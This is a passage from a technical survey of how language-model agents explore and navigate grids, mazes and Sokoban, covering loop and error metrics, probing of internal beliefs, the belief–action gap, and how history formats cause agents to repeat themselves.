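Seeing enough doesn't guarantee success either. Across the models and ways of keeping notes, agents that saw more than 75% of both digits named them correctly only 26% of the time. When Claude-5-Opus had to rely on its own written notes instead of past images, it covered 80.5% of the strokes but got 13% of the pairs right. When Toh and colleagues assembled the glimpses from those runs into one picture and showed it to the model, it got 67% right. The model had mostly looked in the right places but had trouble putting the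 pieces together, which the coverage score does not measure.

*IntentNav* (2026), a study of agents that look for objects in simulated scenes, points out that full coverage isn't always desirable. An agent that finds its target early has no reason to see the rest of the scene.

The revisit rate also needs a baseline, which depends on the map. When depth-first search covers a whole maze without loops and returns to the start, it crosses every passage twice, once into a new cell and once back, so its revisit rate is 50%. The hidden picture has no walls, so an agent can sweep it with hardly any revisits. Gemini-3.7-Flash revisited on 45.1% of its moves when it relied on free-form notes. That rate would be normal in the maze, but in the picture it means almost half the moves were wasted.

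### Narrower definitions of a loop

Other studies try to exclude harmless revisits. *IntentNav* counts a step as redundant only if the agent is within 0.3 metres of an earlier position and the explored area hasn't grown. Steps back that reveal something new are therefore not counted as redundant, but steps retraced out of a dead end still are.

*TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostics for agents, ignores the first trip round a cycle and counts only identical trips that immediately follow it. In the sequence A, B, A, B, A, only the last two of the four moves count. An agent can therefore wander around the same few rooms by a different route each time without its moves being counted.

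*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as repeated from its third use in the same state. It treats repetition only as a sign that the agent may need help, because successful runs also contain repetition. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where agents move from one Wikipedia page to another, uses the broadest definition and counts any second visit to a page as a loop. It also measures how often agents still reach the target after looping. On the difficult tasks, nearly all models looped in more than 80% of runs and had success rates below 25%.

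Another approach is to judge exploration by its result. Guan and colleagues multiply the amount an agent explored by 1 − *R*, where *R* is the final reward between 0 and 1, and call the product wasted exploration. By this measure, a sensible search counts as waste if the agent later fails for an unrelated reason, and an aimless search does not if the agent gets full reward.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides the missing reward instead. If an environment offers 10 points, and the agent discovers enough to earn 7 but earns only 4, then 3 of the 6 missing points are due to poor exploration and 3 to poor exploitation. This split describes the run as a whole, but it doesn't identify the moves that lost the points.

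### Tasks that depend on one another

Park and colleagues wanted to make that distinction for single moves, without knowing the agent's strategy or reading its reasoning. They needed an environment where an observer can tell at every step whether the agent should look for something new or use what it has found.

Each partly hidden grid contains four, six or eight tasks. The tasks depend on one another, as in a recipe where making tomato pasta requires pasta and tomato sauce. Some tasks require all of their prerequisites, and others require any one of them. The agent completes a task by standing on its cell once the prerequisites are done. If it arrives too early, it has to come back.

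When the agent finds a task, it learns the names of the tasks directly before and after it, but not where they are. The names are random codes such as D7UX, so the agent can't guess the order from general knowledge. The run ends when the agent completes the goal task or has made three times as many moves as the map has open cells.

At any step, a task may be completed, not yet found, or found but still missing prerequisites. It is *pending* if the agent has found it and has since met its prerequisites, so that only the return trip remains. A cell is unobserved if the agent hasn't entered it but has visited a cell next to it. The pending tasks and unobserved cells determine where a useful move can lead.

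| Situation | Target cells | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | All unobserved cells | Explore |
| The goal task is pending | The goal's cell | Exploit |
| Only other tasks are pending, and no unobserved cells remain | Cells of the pending tasks | Exploit |
| Only other tasks are pending, and unobserved cells remain | Unobserved cells and cells of the pending tasks | Either |

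The last row avoids penalising a reasonable strategy. Suppose a pending task is five moves away through known cells, or seven moves away by a route that crosses five unseen ones. The longer route may reveal another task and save a trip later. The agent can't know in advance whether it will, so the metric penalises neither choice.

### The gain test

A move passes the *gain test* if it enters a target cell or shortens the distance to at least one target. A move that does neither is an error. Since getting closer to any one target is enough, the agent may visit the targets in any order.

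This test alone catches the oscillation in the corridor from the first section, if we treat the goal there as a task the agent hasn't found yet. When the agent reaches the wall at (3,0), the only unobserved cell is (0,1), near the start. Each step toward the start then counts as a gain and each step toward the wall as an error, so the memoryless agent makes an error on every second move. Depth-first search makes no errors, because its retreat from the wall leads straight to (0,1), although it scored only 0.6 on SPL.

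However, an agent with two targets in opposite directions can oscillate without ever failing the test. For example, an agent in a corridor of four cells numbered −1, 0, 1 and 2 may have visited only the middle two. A step from 0 to 1 brings it closer to cell 2, and a step from 1 to 0 brings it closer to cell −1. The agent can keep moving between 0 and 1, with every move counted as progress, and never reach either end.

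### The stale score

Park and colleagues therefore also look at the path since the agent last made progress. Progress means entering an unobserved cell or completing a pending task, and it resets all the counts. For the stretch since then, let *V* be the set of cells the agent has stood on, *E* the set of passages it has used, and *m* the number of times it has visited a cell or crossed a passage. The *stale score* is

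*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*

*c* = |*E*| − |*V*| + 1

*e* = Σ max { *m*(passage) − 2, 0 }, summed over the passages in *E*

*n* = Σ max { *m*(cell) − 2, 0 }, summed over the cells in *V*

The first term, *c*, counts closed loops. A path without loops has one more cell than passages, which makes *c* zero. Each new loop adds one to *c*. The terms *e* and *n* count passage crossings and cell visits beyond the second. When there is more than one target, a move that passes the gain test is still an error if it raises *S*.

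In the four-cell corridor, suppose the agent has just entered cell 0 for the first time and now steps back and forth.

| Move | Agent at | Gets closer to | Crossings of the passage | *c* | *e* | *n* | *S* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | cell −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | cell 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
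| 4 | 0 | cell −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | cell 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | yes |

The third crossing is the first error, and every later move also counts as an error until the agent enters a new cell. If it steps to −1 or 2, the counts reset to zero.

The term *c* detects circling sooner than the visit counts would. An agent that walks round a block of four known cells closes the loop on its fourth move, which raises *S* to 1. The score stays at 1 until the agent completes its second lap and arrives at its starting cell for the third time, which raises the score again, as does every move after that.

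The limit of two crossings comes from graph exploration theory, and depth-first search stays within it. For cells, two visits is the smallest limit that allows one return to a junction.

The metric is more lenient than this justification suggests. The classical limit applies to a whole search, as MazeEval's ten-visit rule did, but the stale score resets whenever the agent makes progress. Between resets the agent enters only cells it already knows and learns nothing new, so a perfect planner would never visit the same cell twice in that time. The agent in a long corridor with two open ends could waste two moves after every new cell without the metric counting an error. A flagged move is therefore good evidence of waste, but a low error count doesn't prove that a search was efficient.

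Finally, Park and colleagues classify each error by what the agent should have been doing. It counts as an exploration error if the agent should have explored, an exploitation error if it should have exploited, and both if either was allowed. They then divide each total by the number of steps at which that kind of action was required or allowed.

### Thirteen models

They tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on nine kinds of map, with three runs of each kind per prompt. The best models completed every run. Across the models, success fell almost in a straight line as the logarithm of exploration error rose, and this line accounted for about 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947). Exploitation error was practically unrelated to success (R² = 0.006).

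The strong relationship is partly built into the task. An agent can't complete the goal before it has found the tasks leading to it, so poor exploration directly limits success. A run that uses up its budget has also made three moves for every open cell, and at most a third of those moves can have entered new cells. The rest must be returns, trips to pending tasks or errors, so a failed run can contain many errors.

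An agent can fail with a very low exploitation error, so the result for exploitation doesn't mean that exploitation is unimportant. An agent that never finds the second task of a chain, for example, has little to exploit and few chances to make exploitation errors.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run. They spent similar shares of their steps on pure exploration in the first half of a run, but Gemini explored more in the second half. On one map, two routes of equal length led back to the goal, and Claude took the one through known cells while Gemini went through unvisited ones. Neither choice is an error, because unvisited cells might reveal something useful on a map with tasks left to find, while known cells carry no risk of an unexpected obstacle.

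### One sentence of advice

The four versions of the prompt were identical except for a sentence of strategic advice. One version omitted it, and the others told the model to favour exploration, favour exploitation or balance the two. GPT-4.1 made the fewest exploration errors with the exploration prompt and the fewest exploitation errors with the exploitation prompt. Its success rate was highest with the exploration prompt, as expected on these maps. The metric responds to a deliberate change in strategy, which is some evidence that it measures what it is supposed to.

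In a separate test of GPT-4.1 on 32 maps of 8×8 cells, exploration error rose on maps that demanded more exploration, but exploitation error did not follow the demand for exploitation as closely. Park and colleagues suspect that a few different moves early in a run can lead the agent into such different situations that the totals become hard to compare.

### The same facts in a better order

The baseline agent had its whole history in the prompt. In another experiment, the harness also added a summary at every turn. The summary listed the visited cells, untried cells and obstacles, as described in the first section, along with the position and prerequisites of every task found so far and the tasks that were ready to complete. A conventional program compiled it from the earlier observations using fixed rules.

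| Model | Summary | Success, % | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 63.0 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 92.6 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | no | 51.9 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | yes | 88.9 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

Each success rate comes from 27 runs, so with the summary, GPT-4.1 succeeded in eight more runs and Gemini in ten more. Exploration error fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level for both models. The successful runs also became shorter, even though they probably included harder maps on which the models had previously failed.

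In a sample prompt from step 12, the agent has already found task B_02, and its prerequisite, R_01, is done. The summary lists B_02 as ready and names two reachable cells the agent hasn't visited. Without it, the model would have to connect two messages from different points in its history to realise that it can go back and complete B_02.

These models could plan well enough for most of the maps once the facts were organized for them. Much of their trouble came from having to work out the current state of the map and the tasks from a chronological history. But the experiment supplied all the lists together, so it doesn't show whether listing the unvisited cells or the ready tasks helped more.

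### Pasta instead of codes

With random task names, an agent can't use general knowledge to guide its search, but practical tasks usually have meaningful names. Park and colleagues therefore built four maps about cooking pasta and tested each with random codes and with names such as "Tomato Pasta". Each row of the table gives results from 20 runs.

| Model | Names | Success, % | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
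|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | codes | 15 | 0.284 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | meaningful | 45 | 0.177 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | codes | 25 | 0.181 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | meaningful | 25 | 0.241 | 0.015 |

With meaningful names, GPT-4.1 succeeded in nine runs instead of three and explored with fewer errors. Gemini succeeded equally often either way, but with meaningful names its exploitation error fell to a sixth and its exploration error rose by a third, which Park and colleagues interpret as a bias toward exploitation. Names can also mislead, for instance if an agent assumes the cheese must be near the tomato sauce. With only four maps, the differences are suggestive at best, but they are reason enough not to assume that a model's error rates on coded tasks will carry over to a kitchen or a software project.

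### Comparing agents by their errors

The normalised scores are better for describing agents than for ranking them. Suppose two agents each make five exploitation errors, one over 10 steps with pending tasks and the other over 100, so their scores are 0.5 and 0.05. The second agent may have had more such steps because it found more tasks, or because it took longer to complete the ones it found. Park and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using the scores alongside the success rate. Their classification of a single move doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the map and the agent's path up to that point.

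Classifying an error correctly doesn't show its cause. Toh and colleagues read 1,600 runs of the two-digit test and found agents whose notes described moving to a new region while their moves took them back to one they had already seen. In a log of positions, such an agent looks the same as one that has forgotten where it was.

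## Does a failing agent know where it is?

An agent that walks east into the dead end of the first section's corridor may wrongly believe that (4,0) is open. It may also know about the wall and output "right" anyway, or want to be at (3,0), perhaps because an object lies there. A clearer map might correct the belief and clearer instructions might correct the preference, but perhaps neither would help an agent that fails to act on what it already knows.

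The distinction also matters to evaluators who try to infer an AI system's goals by watching it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods do this by estimating the preferences that would best explain an agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique combination of what an agent wants and how it plans. An agent that hovers around (3,0) could be a perfect planner that wants to be there, or a greedy one that wants to reach G. It could even want to avoid (3,0) and always pick the worst move. Watching it in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. The evaluator has to add an assumption, such as that the agent isn't trying to fail.

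One approach is to ask how much of its ability an agent uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

An agent scores 0 if it does no better than random moves and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. If random moves would earn 10 points and full use would earn 70, an agent that earns 40 scores 0.5. The agents' abilities were estimated by testing each part of a block-building task separately. Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times before building. The score helps distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it, but it can't show what an agent believed when it made a particular move.

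### What a probe can show

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from these numbers. If a probe can predict which cell the agent occupies, the activations contain information about the agent's position.

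A model may not use all the information in its activations, which can include leftovers from earlier processing that play no part in later computation (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the common view that a simple linear probe finds features the model itself uses, while a more complex one may pick up features the model ignores. To find out whether the information affects the agent's moves, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the moves change.

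### A useless key and a blurred map

Raghu Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, which saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with wall densities from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers used low reasoning effort because the model otherwise failed to finish its reasoning on large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

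The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on 7×7 grids and 79% of the time on 15×15 grids. Walls mattered more than size, with accuracy falling from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes without loops. The prompt contained the whole map, so the agent didn't need to explore or remember, and these errors must have other causes.

In another test, a locked door blocked the route and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. They suspect the model has learned from games that keys are worth collecting.

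The 75% is less striking than it sounds because the model made few errors in this test, with 97% of its moves optimal. Every step to a new cell takes the agent either closer to the key or farther away, so even an agent indifferent to the key might head toward it in about half of its errors. The prompt for these grids also explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must have one to open a door, so the instructions could be part of the reason the model moved toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model took the key in 67% of runs. An evaluator who saw only these moves might conclude that the agent wants keys, but it may have misunderstood what they were for.

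To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each cell from activations at the last three tokens of the prompt. A small neural network identified about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe identified at most 39%. The neural probe usually labelled the goal's true cell as the goal, but on 15×15 grids it gave about a dozen cells that label. The cell it rated most likely to hold the agent was the agent's true position 83% of the time on 7×7 grids and 40% on 15×15 grids. Even on the largest grids, the estimated positions were less than two cells off on average.

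They then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if this decoded map were true.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true grid, % | Moves optimal on the decoded map, % | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9×9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11×11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13×13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15×15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Density 0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no wrong moves |
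| Density 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| Density 1 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average, 58% of the wrong moves fit the decoded map, and the researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. They may be right, but some wrong moves would fit any map by chance. Two of the four directions are often optimal in open space, while only one is in a maze without loops, and this could explain part of the fall from 88% to 37%. The true grid also matched the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did.

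The exact grid remained in the prompt, so the model could consult it while reasoning even if the information at the end of the prompt was blurred. A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers ran the model on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers together did change it, but only at the tokens of the grid or immediately before the action. The probe had therefore found real information about the grid, but at a place where changing it had little effect.

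Reasoning also changed what the probes could decode from the model's activations. After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe for upcoming moves became more accurate at predicting the next move, rising from 42% to 66%. For plans of five or more moves, the probe did better with activations from before the reasoning, although it got only 7% of five-move plans entirely right.

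### Tunnel vision in the fog

In an appendix, Arghal and colleagues describe testing GPT-OSS-20B on a grid mostly hidden by fog. The agent could see up to three cells away unless a wall blocked the view, and cells it had seen stayed visible. The prompt also included its past positions and actions. The agent backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither high reasoning effort nor including its earlier reasoning in the history solved these problems.

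The model reasoned almost entirely about the next step from its current cell and hardly ever about its past actions. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking either, even at high effort. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, didn't walk into walls, but its reasoning had the same narrow focus, which the researchers call "tunnel vision". This fits the needless backtracking mentioned earlier. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to mazes.

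The researchers give no counts for these behaviours, so it isn't clear how much the behaviours hurt performance. GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every run of the 5×5-window study, where cells also stayed visible once uncovered, so the model can navigate under fog at least on some maps. The researchers left partial observability out of their main experiments because they couldn't tell whether failures there came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

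### The belief–action gap

Some of the same researchers later tried to measure how much of an agent's error comes from uncertainty about its situation and how much from choosing badly given what it believes (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*). They again used GPT-OSS-20B, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on one fixed 9×9 grid. At each step the model saw the full grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier positions or actions. The study therefore doesn't test memory, and because it used only one layout, its results may not carry over to other maps.

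Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance it is at junction X and a 40% chance it is at junction Y. The table shows how much the agent values the place each move would lead to.

| Move | Value if at X | Value if at Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Given the agent's beliefs, going right scores 2 points less on average than going up, the better choice. This loss is the *belief–action gap*. Going up scores 6 on average, while an agent that knew its position would always score 10. This difference of 4 is the *value of perfect state information*. The two differences add up to the expected regret of 6 for going right.

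Let *g*(*s*, *a*) be the value of the place that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and let E be the average over the states the agent considers possible. Then

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*g*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max over *a′* of *g*(*s*, *a′*)] − max over *a′* of E[*g*(*s*, *a′*)]

Δ = *R* + *I*

where *R* is the belief–action gap, *I* is the value of perfect state information and Δ is the expected regret.

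Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door, and its values by inverse reinforcement learning from its moves. They made both estimates for 3,194 decisions in 200 runs, once for the action the model chose when it had to answer immediately and once for the action it chose after reasoning. "New states" are situations on which they had not trained the probes. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded belief is.

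| Quantity | All decisions, before → after reasoning | New states, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap, *R* | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of state information, *I* | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

The gap fell by about 43% after reasoning, even though the agent's position became harder to decode. In new states, the share of cases where the probe found the exact cell fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after, and the share where it came within one cell fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its representation of the grid more precise.

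The gap could also have fallen for another reason, because a less certain belief can reduce it by itself. If the agent in the example were certain it was at X and still went right, the gap would be 10 and the value of information zero. With the 60–40 belief, the same move and the same values give a gap of only 2. The researchers also fitted separate sets of values before and after reasoning. In new states, the values correctly predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Values that fit the actions better tend to make those actions look more consistent, so part of the fall in the gap may come from the method.

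Direct questions give simpler evidence that a model can have a fact and not act on it. Three times, the model tried to walk into a wall but correctly answered that the direction was blocked when the researchers asked about it separately. This resembles the knowing–doing gap in bandit tasks, though three cases can't show how common such failures are in navigation. The question may also have prompted the model to look at a part of the grid it had ignored when choosing its move.

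### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues tracked how 1,276 decisions formed by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and making it choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They define *commitment* as the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changes. Half of the decisions had reached this point by 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference.

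The rest of the reasoning was not necessarily wasted, since commitment can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference had a 9% chance of changing again before the reasoning ended.

Changes of preference rarely coincided with corrected beliefs. For a subset of decisions, the researchers also asked about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door as the reasoning went on. An answer switched between right and wrong at only 14 of 682 changes. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. But the questions covered only the immediate surroundings, so a model could identify every neighbouring wall correctly and still change which corridor it treats as the way to the key.

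The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its move. When the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, it usually followed the reasoning. The move from the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the grid's original move. The researchers also tried adding one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. When the probability of the model's eventual move was below 0.7, this sentence changed its preferred move every time. When the probability was 0.95 or above, it still did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6%.

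Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at a place in the last 12 reasoning tokens where a probe could predict well how decided the model was. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations in that stretch at one layer worked in 20.8% of cases. The researchers tested only some layers and types of edit, so these activations may still matter in ways the edits missed.

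Other networks have internal plans that affect their moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a small network trained only on that puzzle. The network has a representation of its plan that influences its actions and predicts them about 50 steps ahead. It also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This oscillation helps the network plan by giving it extra time to compute, and training rewards it.

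### Sokoban and irreversible dead ends

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked goal cells. The player can push one box at a time but never pull (*PACE*, 2026), so a box in a corner stays there. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses the term *trap states* for positions from which the goal is unreachable, which are also commonly called *deadlocks*.

An agent can walk out of an ordinary dead end. In the corridor from the first section, getting back out from (3,0) takes three moves. But if the agent stands at (0,0) and pushes a box from (1,0) toward the wall, it can't move the box back, because it would have to push from the east side and the box blocks the only way there. The box could not be recovered once it entered the corridor, two pushes before reaching the end.

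A record of visited positions can't undo a push that causes a deadlock, so the agent has to foresee the deadlock or restart the level. It may not notice its mistake for some time, because the box still moves and even gets closer to the goal.

*SokoBench* (2026) suggests that models may fail at puzzles like Sokoban because they are weak at basic operations rather than because planning is difficult.

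### Errors of seeing and errors of planning

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested these basic operations separately, on the same kinds of boards that the models had to solve. Each model had to name the object in a cell, give the cell's row and column, predict the result of one move and track the player over up to 20 moves. It then had to solve complete levels. Every board came both as an image and as text, so the difference in accuracy between the two formats measures how much accuracy the model lost by having to read the image.

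Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model had a problem applying the rules if it couldn't reliably predict single moves even from text. If it could predict them, but was less accurate with images than with text at both locating cells and solving levels, they concluded that its main problem was seeing. They attributed the remaining models' failures to planning.

The table shows accuracy with images first and text second. The models could make up to three moves before seeing the board again.

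| Model | Locating a cell, % | Predicting a move, % | Sokoban solved, % | Mazes solved, % | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 90 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 81 / 85 | 100 / 96 | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 84 | 100 / 100 | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23 / 83 | 50 / 81 | 6 / 32 | 47 / 84 | Seeing |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 30 / 81 | 29 / 29 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 14 | Rules |
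| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11 / 25 | 21 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 6 | Rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6 / 25 | 24 / 30 | 0 / 5 | 9 / 66 | Rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 1 / 4 | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 | Rules |

GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could predict the result of almost any single push, yet 131 of their 140 failed Sokoban episodes ended in a deadlock. Many of these deadlocks may have been easy to foresee. When GPT-6.1 had to give its whole plan at once from an image, 37 plans ended in a deadlock. In 24 of them, the model had pushed a box into a corner or against a wall from which the box could not reach a goal. GPT-6.1 solved 79% of these levels with one box and 45% with three. The figures were similar when it was given text instead, at 77% and 53%, so the extra difficulty with three boxes probably didn't come from reading the image.

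Both models solved nearly all the mazes, where every move can be undone. Sokoban's irreversible pushes probably explain much of the difference in results, but the mazes are also easier to plan because they have no boxes to arrange.

The smaller models fit the suggestion in *SokoBench* better. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had trouble counting rows and columns in an image. Printing the row and column numbers beside the board raised its accuracy in locating cells from 23% to 75%. In 78% of the cases where it mispredicted the result of a move from an image, it had also given the wrong starting position, so it was in effect applying the rules to the wrong position.

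Three of the four models that made rule errors could apply the rules but had trouble locating the two cells ahead of the player on the board. When Zhang and colleagues told them what those cells contained, these three predicted 89% to 98% of moves correctly. The fourth, MiniCPM-V 4.6, still predicted only 23% correctly.

Poor vision can be hard to detect when a task also requires difficult planning, because the model fails most of the time even with text. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to plan a whole Sokoban level at once, it solved 1.3% of levels from images and 8.9% from text, a difference of less than eight percentage points. In mazes, where it could move a few steps at a time, the difference was nearly 38 points. Stronger models can misread images too. GPT-6.1 located only 43% of cells in mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, but 89% when the image included row and column numbers.

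Zhang and colleagues then tested their diagnosis by training only the visual part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 board-reading exercises, which contained no moves, rules or plans. The model's accuracy rose from 23% to 91% in locating cells and from 50% to 89% in predicting moves. Its success rate in solving Sokoban a few moves at a time rose from 6% to 20%. It also solved 67% of mazes in a single plan, up from 14%, although this training included no mazes. Because the language part, which does the planning, was unchanged, the earlier errors must have come largely from misreading the board. Deadlocks still ended about 155 of the 225 Sokoban episodes.

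The same exercises taught Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to locate every cell in the test, but, as the diagnosis had implied, it got no better at predicting single moves.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 8,000 solved Sokoban levels lowered its success rate with text input from 32% to 19% and raised the number of deadlocked episodes from 135 to 159. After training, the model committed to more moves at a time, in a game where pushes can't be undone.

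## How the record of past moves is kept

An agent in a partly hidden maze needs a record of where it has been, whereas a Sokoban player who sees the whole board can choose the next push without remembering the last one. Showing the model the whole record carries a risk, because a long history can lead it to repeat itself.

### One retreat, four records

In the corridor from the first section, the agent starts at (0,0), where it can go up or right. Suppose it moves right three times, tries to go right again at (3,0), hits the wall and steps back to (2,0). The table shows how four kinds of record might describe these five actions.

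| Record | What it might contain | Keeps | Loses | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Each position, its open directions, the action and the result, in order | Everything the agent observed | Nothing, but the model must work out the current state itself | Overlooking an old entry, or copying recent moves |
| Summary | "Explored the corridor to the east. It is closed." | The main finding | The untried exit at (0,0) | Repeating a search, or trusting a wrong conclusion |
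| Free notes | "The goal is to the right." "Blocked, so I'll go back." | Plans and reasons | Any position or exit the agent didn't write down | Losing track of its position, or keeping an early mistake |
| Map | (0,0) to (3,0) visited, (4,0) wall, (0,1) open and unvisited | Places, walls and untried exits | The order of the moves and the reasons for them | Trusting a wrong entry, or not using a correct one |

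The raw log shows the way out only in its first entry, which lists "up" as an open direction. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model with a full log has to find such facts repeatedly in a growing text. Notes contain only what the model thinks to write down. The note-writing agents Potapov tested, for example, didn't try to draw a whole map.

A program can also keep the map. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the prompt includes a map of free, blocked and unknown cells, with an instruction not to reconstruct it from the conversation. *VLN-MME* (2025) describes agents whose prompts list the places they have visited and the connections between places. A model that has to write the map itself may put a wall in the wrong cell and then plan a route around that wall.

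### How an agent comes to imitate itself

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt because language models are good at imitating them. An agent's history is much like a set of examples, but the agent produced them itself and some are mistakes. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models imitate their own earlier replies anyway, a tendency they call *conversational inertia*.

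Wan and colleagues draw some of their evidence from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They found that tokens in a new reply give unusually high weight to tokens near the same position in earlier replies, which appears as diagonal lines on a chart of attention weights. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies increased steadily, while attention to the observations stayed about the same.

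We would expect copying to produce this pattern, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern doesn't prove copying causes the failures. Replies in a fixed format might also produce diagonal lines, even if the agent chooses a different action each time.

Wan and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by giving an agent invented histories. They started it from the same maze cell 64 times with each of two histories, one showing a direct route to that cell (left, left, up, up) and the other a loop (right, left, right, left). With the last six turns in the prompt, the agent reached the goal in only 3.1% of runs after the loop. The invented moves dropped out of the prompt after six steps, but by then the agent had added its own looping moves. When the harness instead cut the history to one turn whenever it reached twelve turns, the agent succeeded in 32.8% of runs.

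### Shorter histories

Wan and colleagues call this periodic cut *clipping*. They also trained models to resist inertia. At each step, a model chose one action using its full history and another using only the recent turns. When the two actions differed, training made the model favour the one based on the shorter history. This method does not require knowing which action was better.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores with reasoning mode turned off. The "summary" harness clips the history but adds a summary of what it removes. In most environments, the "full" history was limited to 20 to 60 turns.

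| Environment | Full | Last six turns | Summary | Clipped | Clipped, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 39.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 91.5 |
| ALFWorld | 61.0 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
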